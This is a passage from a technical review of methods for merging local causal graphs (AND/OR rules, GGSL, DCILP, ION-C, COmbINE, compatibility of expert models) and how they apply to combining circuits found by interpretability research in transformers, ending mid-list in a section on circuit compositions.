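Niinimäki and Parviainen also tested SLL+G, which uses the OR rule to select candidate edges instead of final ones. A greedy search then builds the graph by making whichever change improves the score most, but it can add only candidate edges. In the five-variable example, the false edge between t and v would be a candidate. The search should reject it once v has arrows from both u and w, because the extra edge adds complexity without improving the fit. But a greedy search can stop before reaching the best graph, and SLL+G is not guaranteed to be correct even with unlimited data.

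Max-min hill-climbing, an earlier algorithm that inspired SLL+G, also combines local searches with a greedy scored search. Tsamardinos, Brown and Aliferis (2006) included a symmetry check in the algorithm's search for neighbours in *The max-min hill-climbing Bayesian network structure learning algorithm*, so it resembles the AND rule more than the OR rule. If one local search misses a true edge, the scored search can't restore it. In experiments that produced 4,290 networks and took a year of processor time, the algorithm still made fewer structural errors on average than six other algorithms, except that greedy equivalence search (GES) did better with 1,000 samples.

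Niinimäki and Parviainen compared SLL+C and SLL+G with three other algorithms on simulated data from networks of 20 to 200 variables. They measured how well each learned graph fitted the data and counted its structural errors, which are missing, extra or wrongly directed edges. In most cases SLL+C fitted the data less well than the other methods, but it made clearly fewer structural errors. Ordinary greedy search fitted the data surprisingly well but made many more structural errors.

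A graph can therefore predict the data well and still get many of the causes wrong. Circuit researchers face the same risk if they choose between merged circuits by faithfulness alone, because very different sets of edges can reproduce the same behaviour.

### Growing one graph outward

Gao and colleagues object that the AND rule is arbitrary and lets one bad local search damage the whole graph. Their method, graph growing structure learning (GGSL), builds a single graph from the start. It learns the neighbourhood of one randomly chosen variable, then those of its neighbours, and continues outward. Each new search includes the target's existing neighbours and spouses, along with all variables that haven't yet been targets.

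GGSL also searches each neighbourhood a second time, looking for spouses and reconsidering variables that the first pass discarded. In the five-variable example, the second pass around t brings back w, which is a spouse of t because both affect u. With all five variables present, the best graph has no edge between t and v, so GGSL can remove the false edge without checking v's list.

However, later searches can't correct some early mistakes. Suppose A is the first target and its search misses a true neighbour, B. When B becomes the target, GGSL excludes A from the search because A has already been a target and the graph has no edge between them, so the missing edge can never be added. When a new search contradicts an existing arrow, GGSL keeps the existing one, on the grounds that earlier searches used more variables and are more likely to be right.

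Gao and colleagues compared GGSL with SLL+C on four benchmark networks, using 1,000 samples and ten runs for each. Both methods need a solver to find the best graph for each small set of variables, and the researchers tried three: dynamic programming (DP), constrained structure learning (CSL) and GOBNILP. The table shows average fit scores, with SLL+C before the slash and GGSL after it. Scores closer to zero are better.

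| Network (variables) | DP | CSL | GOBNILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm (37) | −14,774 / −11,558 | −11,437 / −11,033 | −10,337 / −10,575 |
| Child (20) | −13,548 / −12,690 | −12,811 / −12,600 | −12,811 / −12,600 |
| Hailfinder (56) | −62,282 / −54,552 | −58,138 / −57,794 | −54,193 / −53,412 |
| Child3 (60) | −38,713 / −37,271 | −38,635 / −37,258 | −38,303 / −36,950 |

GGSL scored better in 11 of the 12 comparisons. It lost on Alarm with GOBNILP by 238 points, which is less than the standard deviation of either method's scores (410 for SLL+C and 269 for GGSL). Some of its wins are also small compared with the variation between runs, including the 344-point win on Hailfinder with CSL.

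The solver sometimes mattered more than the joining method. On Alarm, SLL+C's score improved by more than 4,400 points when GOBNILP replaced dynamic programming, although both solvers are supposed to find the best graph for each small set. On Child, GGSL beat CSL and GOBNILP when those solvers learned the whole network at once (−12,600 compared with −12,690). An exact solver should lose only if some limit on its search excluded the better graph. These inconsistencies make it hard to attribute the differences in the table to the joining methods alone.

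The comparison also measured only fit, on which SLL+C had already done poorly in Niinimäki and Parviainen's tests. It doesn't show that GGSL recovers more of the true edges.

GGSL was much faster than SLL+C with dynamic programming, taking 1,119 seconds instead of 39,581 on Child3. With GOBNILP, it was slower on all four networks.

### Resolving all conflicts together

The methods so far settle disagreements edge by edge or in a fixed order. *DCILP* (Dong, Sebag and colleagues, 2024) instead treats the whole merge as one optimization problem. It first estimates every variable's Markov blanket, then learns in parallel a separate causal graph for each variable and its blanket. Finally, it joins these graphs using integer linear programming, which finds the best yes-or-no choices subject to linear constraints.

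A search limited to one variable's blanket can leave out a common cause. Suppose z affects both a and b, and both affect x. The blanket of x contains a and b but not z. Without z, a local search around x cannot condition on anything that makes a and b independent, so it adds a false edge between them. DCILP therefore keeps only the edges that touch x.

This removes the false edge but doesn't recover every edge direction. While a and b appear joined, x can't be identified as a collider from the data, so the search around x can't determine the direction of its edges to a and b. The search around a can, because a's blanket includes z. The local graph around a then contains a → x, while the one around x contains an undirected edge between a and x.

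Each local graph keeps only the edges that touch its central variable. The graphs centred on i and j therefore overlap only at the edge between i and j, and Dong and colleagues divide the possible conflicts about it into three types:

| Conflict | One local graph | The other local graph |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Directed edge | No edge |
| Type 2 | Directed edge | Edge in the opposite direction |
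| Type 2 | Undirected edge | No edge |
| Type 3 | Directed edge | Undirected edge |

For components of a transformer, where the direction of every edge is known, only the first type can occur.

To join the graphs, DCILP counts votes. Let wᵢⱼ be the number of local graphs that allow i → j, with an undirected edge counting as a vote for each direction. Let eᵢⱼ be 1 if the merged graph contains i → j and 0 otherwise. The program chooses the edges that maximize

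Σ wᵢⱼ · eᵢⱼ

Two further sets of yes-or-no variables connect the edges to the Markov blankets. sᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j share a child, and vᵢⱼₖ is 1 if that child is k. The main constraints are:

- **No edge in both directions:** eᵢⱼ + eⱼᵢ ≤ 1.
- **Every blanket member needs a reason to be there:** if i and j are in each other's blankets, eᵢⱼ + eⱼᵢ + sᵢⱼ ≥ 1. If they are not, sᵢⱼ = 0.
- **A shared child needs an arrow from each parent:** vᵢⱼₖ ≤ eᵢₖ, vᵢⱼₖ ≤ eⱼₖ and vᵢⱼₖ ≤ sᵢⱼ.
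- **Two arrows into a node make it a shared child:** eᵢₖ + eⱼₖ ≤ 1 + vᵢⱼₖ.
- **Spouses must have at least one shared child:** sᵢⱼ ≤ Σₖ vᵢⱼₖ.
- **No edges without votes:** eᵢⱼ = eⱼᵢ = 0 if no local graph joins i and j.

In an example with three variables, A's local graph contains A → C, while C's contains C → A. The local graphs of B and C both contain B → C, and no local graph has an edge between A and B. B → C gets two votes, but A → C and C → A get one each, so voting alone can't decide the direction of the edge between A and C.

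Suppose A and B are in each other's blankets. No edge can join them, so they must share a child, which can only be C. The constraints therefore require both A → C and B → C, for a total of three votes.

Suppose instead that A and B are not in each other's blankets. They can't share a child, so at most one of them can have an arrow into C. The best solution keeps B → C, which has two votes, and chooses C → A, which has one, again for a total of three. Keeping A → C would rule out B → C and reduce the total to one. The votes are the same in both cases, so the blankets determine the direction of the edge between A and C, and the merged graph is B → C → A.

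This makes the result sensitive to errors in the blankets. In the example, a mistake about A and B reverses the edge between A and C. If DCILP omits two true neighbours from each other's blankets, it cannot recover the edge between them. Its current method of estimating blankets is symmetric, so whenever it omits X from Y's blanket, it also omits Y from X's.

The constraints also allow longer cycles. If A → B, B → C and C → A all receive votes from the local graphs, the merged graph can contain all three. When several solutions receive the same number of votes, DCILP chooses the one closest to having no cycles. A researcher could forbid each cycle that appears and solve the problem again, but Dong and colleagues don't know whether this would finish in a reasonable number of rounds. Merged transformer circuits can't contain cycles because all their edges lead from earlier components to later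 ones.

### DCILP's accuracy and speed

Dong and colleagues tested DCILP on simulated data with two existing algorithms for the local searches. GES improves a score by adding and then removing edges, while DAGMA turns the search into a continuous optimization problem. The table gives the median number of structural errors (missing, extra or reversed edges) and the running time:

| Simulated graph | Method | Errors | Seconds |
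|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 variables, about 1,000 edges | DAGMA | 3.4 | 8,554 |
| | DCILP with DAGMA | 46 | 273 |
| | GES | 1,522 | 629 |
| | DCILP with GES | 79 | 328 |
| 800 variables, about 2,400 edges | DAGMA | 7 | 22,953 |
| | DCILP with DAGMA | 914 | 3,406 |
| | DCILP with DAGMA and true blankets | 879 | 4,104 |
| | GES | 2,444 | 12,063 |

On the first graph, DCILP was about 31 times faster than DAGMA and still recovered most of the edges. The second graph has a few variables with many connections, so some local problems are large. DCILP made 914 errors on this graph, compared with 7 for DAGMA. Supplying the true blankets barely reduced the errors, so most of them came from the local searches or the merge.

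DCILP with GES did far better than GES alone on the first graph. Dong and colleagues suggest this is because local searches have more data per variable and the merge removes spurious directions. GES may also leave edges undirected, which could account for part of its high error count.

DAGMA's near-perfect scores depend partly on how the researchers generated the data. When the noise variance differed between variables, DCILP with GES was much more robust than DAGMA.

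Dong and colleagues tested the optimization step by comparing it with simply combining all the local edges. The optimization greatly reduced the share of false edges and lost only a few true ones, leaving more than 90% of the true edges in the merged graph. Enforcing consistency can therefore improve a merge even if it can't repair poor local results.

DCILP used up to 400 processor cores for its local searches, while DAGMA and GES used one each, so it finished sooner but did not necessarily do less computation. Dong and colleagues report a speed-up of about 100 over DAGMA for graphs with at least 400 variables, but the running times they list for such graphs imply speed-ups of 4 to 31. They also report a speed-up of about 270, with similar accuracy, on data simulated from MUNIN, a medical network with 1,041 variables.

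### When a missing edge should override a present one

*CausalSteward* (Tagliapietra, Marchioni and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule for the first type of conflict. The system divides variables into groups that can overlap, and language-model agents help build a causal graph for each group using outside sources, human experts and statistical tests. If two groups contain the same pair of variables but only one group's graph has an edge between them, the system leaves that edge out of the merged graph.

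The rule is justified because a local search omits an edge only when it has found a set of variables that makes the pair independent. That set also exists in the full data, so the edge should be absent there too. A search that keeps an edge has only failed to find such a set within its own group. In the five-variable example, a search over t, u, v and s would produce a false edge between t and v. A search over t, u, v and w would find that fixing u and w makes t and v independent, so the rule correctly omits the edge.

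The rule is valid if the local searches make no errors and the faithfulness assumption holds. With limited data, a weak but real effect can look like independence, and then one local graph that wrongly omits an edge overrides any number that correctly include it. Effects that cancel each other out can cause the same error even with unlimited data. The rule also can't remove a false edge between two variables if no group contains both of them and all the variables needed to separate them. If w is never in the same group as t, u and v, every local graph that includes t and v keeps the false edge between them.

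Tagliapietra and colleagues note that searching for separating sets again in the merged graph would be the most rigorous solution, but that this takes too long for large graphs. They did not test their rule separately from the rest of the system. On a simulated manufacturing problem with 53 variables and 108 true edges, the best version of CausalSteward averaged about 102 structural errors, compared with 108 for a graph with no edges.

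Applying this rule to circuits would require another condition, because circuit researchers often use different prompts for different searches. CausalSteward's groups use different columns of the same table, so an independence in one group holds for the whole dataset. Combining searches on different prompts is closer to combining separate datasets that share only some variables. In the invented network of lists and stories, the edge from P to H has an effect on lists but none on stories. The CausalSteward rule would delete this edge even though both searches are correct.

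Intervening on a model also makes finding an effect more informative than finding none. An effect proves that the edge matters on at least one prompt, while the lack of an effect on one prompt proves little about the others. This favours the OR rule for combining circuits from different prompts, provided that researchers retest disputed edges to remove accidental ones. Some disputed edges may have mattered only because the search had already ablated much of the network, so the retest should also use the intact model. Even then, none of these methods for joining graphs would record which inputs make each edge active.

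## Proofs about when local causal models fit together

The AND and OR rules always return a merged graph, even when no single graph agrees with all the local results. Other researchers have instead asked which whole graphs are consistent with every local one. There may be none, exactly one or many. If there are none, at least one local result, or an assumption behind it, is wrong. Choosing between several consistent graphs requires new evidence or stronger assumptions.

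In this work, the local graphs usually cover different but overlapping sets of variables. An arrow from A to B in a local graph means A affects B directly or through variables the graph omits. A two-headed arrow (A ↔ B) means an omitted variable affects both. If no edge joins A and B, they are independent given some set of the local graph's other variables. A whole graph is consistent with a local graph if it implies the same dependences and independences among the local graph's variables.

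### No graph, one graph or many

Suppose three studies each cover two variables and find A → B, B → C and C → A. Any two of these results fit together. The first two, for example, form the chain A → B → C. But all three together form a cycle, which these causal graphs do not allow, so no whole graph is consistent with all of them. A researcher who checked the local graphs only in pairs would miss the problem.

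Suppose one study finds A → B → C and another finds B → C → D. Neither study measured A and D together, but the only whole graph that fits both findings is the chain A → B → C → D. An arrow from A to D would make A a common cause of B and D. Because the second study omits A, it would then have found an edge between B and D, but it found none. An arrow from D to A is ruled out because it would complete a cycle.

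*ION-C* (Nair, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) gives a case in which two whole graphs fit the same pair of local graphs, X → Y → Z and X → W → Z. Combining the local graphs' edges gives two separate routes from X to Z, so fixing Y leaves the route through W open. But in the first local graph, fixing Y makes X and Z independent, and in the second, fixing W does. Y and W must therefore lie on a single route, so the whole graph is either X → Y → W → Z or X → W → Y → Z.

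Both solutions have an edge between Y and W, although neither local graph contains that edge and nobody measured Y and W together. Merging can therefore recover some edges that every local search missed. Here, each end of the missing edge appears in one of the local graphs. Merging could not recover the edge from S to H in the invented network of lists and stories, because S appeared in neither circuit.

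Knowing the direction of causes can reduce the number of solutions. *Integrating overlapping datasets using bivariate causal discovery* (Dhir and Lee, 2019) gives an example in which one dataset covers X and Y, and another covers Y and Z. Researchers know that Y causes X, and that Y and Z are related only because a hidden variable affects both. An arrow from X to Z would make Y a cause of Z, by way of X. An arrow from Z to X would make the hidden variable a common cause of Y and X. Each arrow contradicts what the researchers know, so neither is possible. A method that uses only independences could not rule them out. Dhir and Lee assume that an algorithm can identify the type of relationship from data on two variables, which is possible only under further assumptions, such as linear effects with non-Gaussian noise.

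### Listing every consistent graph

An algorithm called ION (integration of overlapping networks), published in 2008, was the first to list every whole graph consistent with a set of overlapping local ones. It was so slow that its developers tested it only on graphs with four and six variables. Nair and colleagues rewrote the problem as a set of logical rules for a general-purpose solver. Their version, ION-C, considers every possible set of arrows and rejects any set that breaks a rule:

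- The whole graph has no cycles.
- If a local graph covers two variables and has no edge between them, the whole graph has none either.
- If a local graph contains X → Y, the whole graph contains either that arrow or a directed path from X to Y that passes only through variables the local graph omits.
- If a local graph has no edge between X and Y, the whole graph has no such path between them and no common cause among the omitted variables.

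Nair and colleagues proved that ION-C returns all the consistent graphs and no others. They then split simulated graphs into error-free local graphs and tested ION-C on them. The number of solutions depended mainly on how much the local graphs overlapped. For dense graphs of eight variables split into two local graphs, the median number of solutions was 25,648 when each local graph had five variables, 161 when each had six, and 5 when each had seven.

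A long list of solutions can still be useful if the graphs mostly agree. Of the edges and missing edges that at least 90% of the solutions shared, 99.6% were correct on average. But the solutions agreed on less when the overlap was small. In sparse graphs of 15 variables, 90% of the solutions agreed on about 95% of variable pairs at the highest overlap and on only 38% at the lowest. These results also exclude the hardest cases, because Nair and colleagues tried 234 combinations of settings but report only the 153 for which at least 95 of 100 graphs finished within four hours.

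They also applied ION-C to two rounds of the European Social Survey, which shared eight of the 24 variables. ION-C found 2,046 consistent graphs. Of the 66 edges in the local graphs, 58 appeared in all 2,046. One new edge appeared in 1,984 graphs. It linked a question from one round, about whether the government is responsible for older people's standard of living, to a question from the other, about whether top earners' pay is fair. The edge pointed one way in half of those graphs and the other way in the rest. The link is plausible, but there is no known true graph to check it against.

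A single wrong edge in a local graph can leave ION-C with no solution. To prevent this in the survey, Nair and colleagues pooled the evidence from both rounds when testing the shared variables. They also suggest searching for the consistent set of local graphs that requires the fewest changes to the original ones.

### Dropping the least trusted results

*Constraint-based Causal Discovery from Multiple Interventions over Overlapping Variable Sets* (Triantafillou and Tsamardinos, 2014) presents COmbINE, an algorithm that deals with contradictions between local findings by discarding some of them. COmbINE turns each finding, such as "X and Y have an edge in study 2", into a constraint on the whole graph. It then ranks the constraints by how strongly the statistical tests support them and drops any that conflict with higher-ranked ones.

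COmbINE outputs one summary graph. A solid edge appears in every whole graph that satisfies the remaining constraints, and a dashed edge appears in some but not all of them. For the two chains through Y and W, the summary would show a solid edge between Y and W. With perfect independence tests, COmbINE provably finds exactly the features that all consistent graphs share. But perfect tests would never produce a conflict, so the proof does not cover cases where COmbINE has to drop constraints.

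Ranking can also discard more findings than necessary. If the most trusted finding is wrong and conflicts with two correct findings further down the list, dropping it would restore consistency, but COmbINE keeps it and drops the other two.

Unlike ION, COmbINE can combine experiments in which researchers set different variables. Setting a variable removes the influence of its usual causes, which can hide a relationship. If a hidden variable affects both X and Y, and researchers set X in one study and Y in the other, neither study will show a link between them. COmbINE therefore keeps a dashed edge between two variables if researchers set at least one of them in every study that covers both, unless other findings rule the edge out. It can handle up to 100 variables if each has few causes. An earlier algorithm for the same problem, which also allows cycles but can't handle contradictions, could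 handle about 12.

### When merging rules out a mechanism

The functions that compute each variable may be uncertain even if the whole graph is certain. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2022) studies whether local causal models with known graphs can come from one joint model, and what this requirement reveals about the local models.

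In their worked example, X and Y are independent causes of Z, and all three variables are 0 or 1. One study measures X and Z, another measures Y and Z, and no study measures all three. In the first study, Z is 1 half the time whether X is 0 or 1. Two different mechanisms would produce this result. Z could be a coin flip that doesn't depend on X, or it could equal X when a hidden coin lands heads and be the opposite of X when it lands tails, which is an exclusive-or (XOR) of X and the coin. Setting X by experiment would not distinguish them, because Z would still be 1 half the time. But in an individual case, changing X while keeping the same coin flip would never change Z under the first mechanism and would always change it under the second.

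In general, Z can respond to X in four ways, and a local model assigns a probability to each. If λ is the probability that Z is 0 regardless of X, the first study requires these values:

- Z is always 0: λ
- Z is always 1: λ
- Z copies X: 0.5 − λ
- Z reverses X: 0.5 − λ

Any λ from 0 (XOR) to 0.5 (Z does not depend on X) fits the study. The probability that changing X would change Z is 1 − 2λ, the sum of the last two probabilities.

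The second study finds that Z is never 1 when Y is 0. Suppose Y is 1 in 60% of cases. In the other 40%, Z is 0 whatever X is, so the probability of "always 0" must be at least 0.4. This narrows the range for λ from 0–0.5 to 0.4–0.5, so changing X can change Z in at most 20% of cases, instead of up to 100%. This rules out XOR, even though nobody measured X and Y together. If Y is 1 in only half of cases, λ must be 0.5 and X has no influence on Z.

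In this example the second study already determines Y's model completely, so merging restricts only X's model. In other cases it restricts both. Gresele and colleagues simulated 1,000 random joint models in each of two settings. Merging ruled out some combinations of local models at least 30% of the time, and it sometimes ruled out more than half of the possible range.

Gresele and colleagues prove that, for two independent binary causes of a binary effect, merging can never rule out the local models in which the causes have the least influence on individual cases. Merging can therefore lower the maximum influence that X's own study allowed, but it can't raise the minimum. The calculation also grows very quickly with the number of causes. Two binary causes allow 16 possible functions for Z, three allow 256, and four allow 65,536.

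### Merging models by their equations

Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020), in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, give a condition for when two models with complete equations can merge, and a method for merging them. They have in mind a policymaker whose advisers each understand part of a problem. For every shared variable C, one model has to *dominate* the other, which means that it contains at least as much information about C. Model M₁ dominates M₂ on C if three conditions hold:

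- The direct causes of C in M₂ are the nearest causes of C in M₁ that M₂ also includes. M₁ may have extra variables between them and C.
- In M₁, every path to C from a background variable (one whose value comes from outside the model) goes through one of those direct causes.
- If a researcher sets all the other shared variables to the same values in both models, C has the same value in both.

The models are fully compatible if their shared variables have the same possible values and one model dominates on each shared variable that either model computes. The dominant model can differ between variables. The merged model contains all the variables from both. Each shared variable takes its equation from the model that dominates on it, and every other variable keeps its original equation.

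For example, suppose M₁ has the equations B = 2A and C = B, while M₂ has C = 2A and E = C + D. Both models give C the value 2A, but M₁ includes the intermediate step, so it dominates on C. The merged model is

B = 2A, C = B, E = C + D

Setting B to 10 and D to 5 makes E equal 15. Neither original model could predict this, because M₁ lacks D and E, and M₂ lacks B. If M₂ had instead contained C = 3A, the third condition would fail and the models could not merge.

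Alrajeh and colleagues prove that the merged model has no cycles and preserves each original model's predictions about its own variables. Merging two models in either order gives the same result. With three or more models, each must also be compatible with the merger of the others, so checking pairs is not enough.

Real models often fail these conditions. In one example, two experts advise an aid agency about famine. One believes that political conflict causes famine only by reducing crop yields, and the other that conflict causes famine directly. Neither model dominates on famine, so the agency cannot merge them without deciding which expert is right.

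Alrajeh and colleagues offer two weaker versions. The first compares models only when background variables that appear in just one of them have default values. The second, partial compatibility, also covers models that list different causes for the same variable. In one of their examples, one expert attributes prison disorder to corruption, lax management and prisoners' freedom to roam, while another attributes it to overcrowding, deprivation and prisoners who help to keep order. A fuller model might need all six causes, but neither expert knows how the two sets interact, so the merged model leaves some predictions undefined.

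The list and story circuits from the invented network satisfy the gluing condition but fail the test of Alrajeh and colleagues, because that test compares the two equations for H directly. With p = 3 and q = 2, H writes 5 in the list circuit and 2 in the story circuit, so the circuits are incompatible. Adding s as a background variable with a default value doesn't help, because the merged model can have only one default for s, and lists need s = 1 while stories need s = 0.

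### Algorithms that contradict themselves

So far, the local models have come from different studies or experts. Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Compatibility*, instead run one algorithm on several subsets of the variables in a single dataset and check whether its outputs are compatible. They prove that the outputs will almost certainly be compatible if the algorithm's assumptions hold for every subset and there is enough data. A conflict therefore means that an assumption is false or there is too little data.

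In one of their examples, the PC algorithm returns X → Y when run on X, Y and Z₁, but Y → X when run on X, Y and Z₂. The arrow reverses because the faithfulness assumption fails. Y and Z₂ happen to be independent even though the true graph connects them, so PC treats X as a collider between them. More data would not reveal the error, because the independence holds in the underlying distribution.

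Faller and colleagues argue that researchers should not trust an algorithm that contradicts itself in this way, even if its graph for the full set of variables is right, because it would be right by luck.

Passing the test is weaker evidence. For example, an algorithm could order variables by how unpredictable they are, draw an arrow from each variable to all later ones, and add a possible hidden common cause for every pair. Its outputs on different subsets of variables would always fit together, but they would provide no information about causes. Circuit searches can produce similarly uninformative agreement, as when EAP-IG returned the same circuit for IOI and Boolean logic.

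Faller and colleagues also turned the test into a score and tried it on 100 simulated datasets. Graphs from less self-compatible runs tended to contain more errors (a partial correlation of 0.52, controlling for the true graph's density). When they used the score to choose between two settings of the algorithm, they chose the better setting for 68% of datasets and the worse one for 28%. They do not know what score would justify trusting a graph.

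In *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove which parts of a local graph are reliable enough to keep when there are hidden variables and selection bias. Selection bias means that the way cases enter the data creates associations. For example, if two genes both help cells survive, they can become associated among the surviving cells even if neither affects the other.

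Their algorithm, LoCaLS, finds the Markov blanket of a target variable and learns a graph of the target and its blanket. They prove that the target has edges to the same variables in this local graph as in the graph that a search over all the measured variables would find. If a researcher used every variable as a target in turn, the two searches for each edge would agree, so the AND and OR rules would return the same edges.

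The guarantee does not cover everything else in the local graph. Two variables in the blanket can appear to form a collider that the whole graph does not contain. A real collider at the target can also go undetected if the variables needed to recognise it lie outside the blanket. LoCaLS therefore discards uncertain results and searches around further variables until it has determined the arrows at the target or no remaining search could help.

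The proof assumes perfect independence tests and faithfulness. An edge in the whole graph can come from a hidden variable or selection bias rather than a direct cause.

### Checking one input or every input

Testing whether two models are compatible can take an impractical amount of time. For one setting of the shared variables, a researcher only has to compute C in both models and compare the results. But the models have to agree for every setting, and 40 binary variables have about a trillion settings. Alrajeh and colleagues prove that checking compatibility is co-NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the models. They take a logical formula and build one model in which C is the value of the formula and another in which C is always 1. The two models agree on C everywhere exactly when the formula is true for every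 combination of values, and deciding whether a formula has this property is already known to be co-NP-hard.

A similar argument applies to circuits, although their proof does not mention neural networks. A circuit is sufficient for one input if, run alone, it gives the same output as the full network on that input, and sufficient for all inputs if it does so on every input. Checking sufficiency for one input requires running the network and the circuit once each.

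The second can be as hard as checking a logical formula. Simple neurons can compute logical operations on inputs of 0 and 1: max(0, a + b − 1) is 1 only if a and b are both 1, and 1 − a reverses a. A network can therefore compute the truth value of any formula, φ, and output

1 + (φ − 1)

where the first 1 is a constant added at the end. If a researcher ablates every neuron to zero, only that constant remains and the output is always 1. The empty circuit is therefore sufficient for all inputs only if the formula is always true. A method that could quickly find the smallest circuit sufficient for all inputs would also solve this problem, since it would reveal whether the smallest circuit is empty.

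Finding the smallest circuit can be hard even for one input. Suppose the output is a sum of contributions from many neurons, some positive and some negative. A researcher can remove a group of neurons without changing the output only if their contributions sum to zero. Deciding whether such a group exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard. Requiring only an approximate match can make the search much easier, because many groups can have nearly equal sums. Chen and colleagues use the same fact about sets of edges to explain low-overlap circuits.

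These are worst-case results, so they don't show that checking a circuit in a particular trained model is infeasible. A researcher can still estimate how often a circuit fails by testing it on random inputs. But such a test can't guarantee that the circuit works on every input, and a whole-model account has to cover rare inputs too.

### What carries over to neural networks

None of the merging methods above was designed for neural networks, and none of their proofs concerns one. Applying them to circuits is an inference, and it depends on how the two settings differ:

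| | Causal graphs learned from data | Circuits in a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Possible edges | Unknown | Fixed by the architecture |
| Direction of edges | Often uncertain | From earlier components to later ones |
| Measuring all variables together | Often impossible | Possible on every run |
| Repeating one case with a single change | Impossible | Routine |
| Meaning of a missing edge | Two variables are independent | The effect was too small on the prompts tested |
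| Meaning of a variable | Usually agreed in advance | Often disputed |

Several of these differences make merging easier. If X, Y, W and Z were components in successive layers, only X → Y → W → Z would fit the two local chains, because W could not affect Y. Researchers could also patch the connection between Y and W instead of inferring it. When several merged circuits remain possible, researchers can next test the edges that differ between them, as Nair and colleagues suggest doing with ION-C's output.

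The ambiguity that Gresele and colleagues study is also easier to resolve. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with only X changed and see whether Z changes, which would distinguish the coin flip from XOR. The ambiguity returns if the researcher reports only an average over prompts, because opposite effects can cancel.

But the faithfulness assumption, on which the proofs for COmbINE and LoCaLS depend, is a poor fit for neural networks, partly because their computation is deterministic. Suppose A determines B exactly, with a different value of B for each value of A, and C depends only on B. Then A and B carry the same information, so C is independent of B given A and of A given B. An algorithm that deletes an edge whenever it finds such an independence would leave C with no causes, although B directly causes it. The problem is worse if we know the whole input, because that fixes every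 activation.

Intervening solves this version of the problem, since changing B while keeping A fixed changes C. Redundancy is harder to deal with, because none of the edges into an either-or node appears to matter when they are tested one at a time.

Treating edges as either present or absent can also make correct measurements appear contradictory. Suppose a component affects the output through two routes that each contribute 0.6, and researchers ignore effects smaller than 1. A search that tests one route at a time removes both, but a search that tests the whole component measures an effect of 1.2 and keeps it. ION-C would treat these results as contradictory and return no graph. To avoid this, a merged account should record the size of each effect, along with the prompts and ablation method used to measure it.

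Self-compatibility is still a useful check on circuit searches, but failing it is weaker evidence against the method than it is in causal discovery. The proof by Faller and colleagues applies to algorithms that aim to recover one true graph. Most circuit searches look for any set of edges sufficient for a task, so a conflict is evidence against the search method only if the researcher expected a unique answer.

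The compatibility condition of Alrajeh and colleagues carries over best to circuits, because it compares what the models compute and does not assume faithfulness. A researcher could apply it by setting the nodes shared by two circuits to the same values and checking whether both explanations predict the same result. Testing every setting is rarely feasible, so the researcher would usually have to test a sample.

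However, Alrajeh and colleagues assume that two experts who use the same variable mean the same thing by it. Circuit researchers can't assume this, because explanations of the same head can differ, as they do for induction heads. Before using the test to compare two explanations, researchers have to state which activations correspond to each value of each variable, as an alignment does in causal abstraction. If the explanations use different directions in the same head's output, they don't conflict, and the merged model needs two variables for that head.

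## Experiments that combine circuits in small networks

Researchers can check a merged explanation of a neural network by intervening on the network and comparing the result with the explanation's prediction. Most of these experiments use small networks or tasks with few possible inputs, where researchers can run nearly every test.

### Choosing a causal model for each input

Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, until it solved the task perfectly. They then tested several causal models of what the network had computed by each layer. In one, an intermediate variable P holds X + Y, and the output is P + Z. In others, P holds the sum of a different pair or only one of the numbers. For each causal model, they searched every layer for a subspace of the residual stream that behaves like P under interchange interventions.

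Up to layer 4, the causal models in which P is a single number fitted well, so the network had apparently not begun to add. By layer 11, it had added all three numbers. In between, every partial sum fitted some interventions but not others. X + Y fitted best, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so at the position of Y it has access to X but not to Z.

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) such as 70% is hard to interpret. The causal model might be right for most inputs and wrong for the rest, or it might misdescribe the mechanism and still predict many outputs. To address this, Pîslar and colleagues use a combine operation that divides the inputs into groups and assigns a causal model to each group. For any input, only the variables in its group's model have values. In their example, the combined model adds X, Y and Z. It computes X + Y first when X is at most 3,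 computes Y + Z first when X is between 4 and 6, and adds all three numbers at once when X is larger. For 2 + 5 + 4, it computes 7 and then 11, and for 5 + 5 + 4, it computes 9 and then 14.

Adding all three at once is a trivial model of the kind described earlier, because its P is simply the answer. Pîslar and colleagues therefore measure the strength of a combined model as

strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model) / (all inputs)

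To form the groups, they test every pair of inputs in both directions under every causal model. For each model, they rank the inputs by how many tests they pass, then add inputs to a group until its IIA would fall below a chosen threshold. They assign the largest group to its model and repeat the procedure on the remaining inputs. Inputs that no model can explain go to the trivial model.

They also fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 64 logical expressions, such as "not (X and not Y)". In layer 10, with a required IIA of 100%, none of the causal models they compared explained more than about half of the inputs on its own, but one combination explained 75% and another 88%. When they lowered the threshold to 80%, single models already covered every input, so combining them added nothing. The arithmetic results in layer 7 followed the same pattern, with combinations helping at thresholds of 90% or more.

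These gains need some discounting. The procedure starts with the largest group that any single model can explain, so a combination can never score lower than its best member. Adding a causal model known to be false would show how much of the gain comes only from the extra freedom of having another model.

The combined model also makes no predictions about interventions between inputs from different groups. If the source input belongs to the Y + Z group, the variable for X + Y is empty, so there is no value to copy into the base input. When two groups split the inputs evenly, about half of all source and base pairs mix the groups. In the invented network of lists and stories, those are the pairs that would reveal the edge from S to H.

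Formally, a combined model is one causal model, since it specifies a function for every variable on every input. But the procedure returns each group as a list of inputs instead of a rule such as "X is at most 3". Such lists are manageable for 64 expressions or 1,000 sums, but nobody could write one for all the text a language model might read. A combined model is better described as a list of accounts with an index of which inputs each one covers. It would become a single account if researchers found the activation that determines an input's group and showed that patching it makes the network switch from one group's computation to another's.

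### Unions of circuits for related tasks

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, merged the circuits themselves. They trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters on ten operations that edit strings. Given A B C D, the six operations that take a single string produce these outputs:

- **Copy:** A B C D
- **Echo:** A B C D D
- **Repeat:** A B C D A B C D
- **Reverse:** D C B A
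- **Swap:** D B C A
- **Shift:** B C D A

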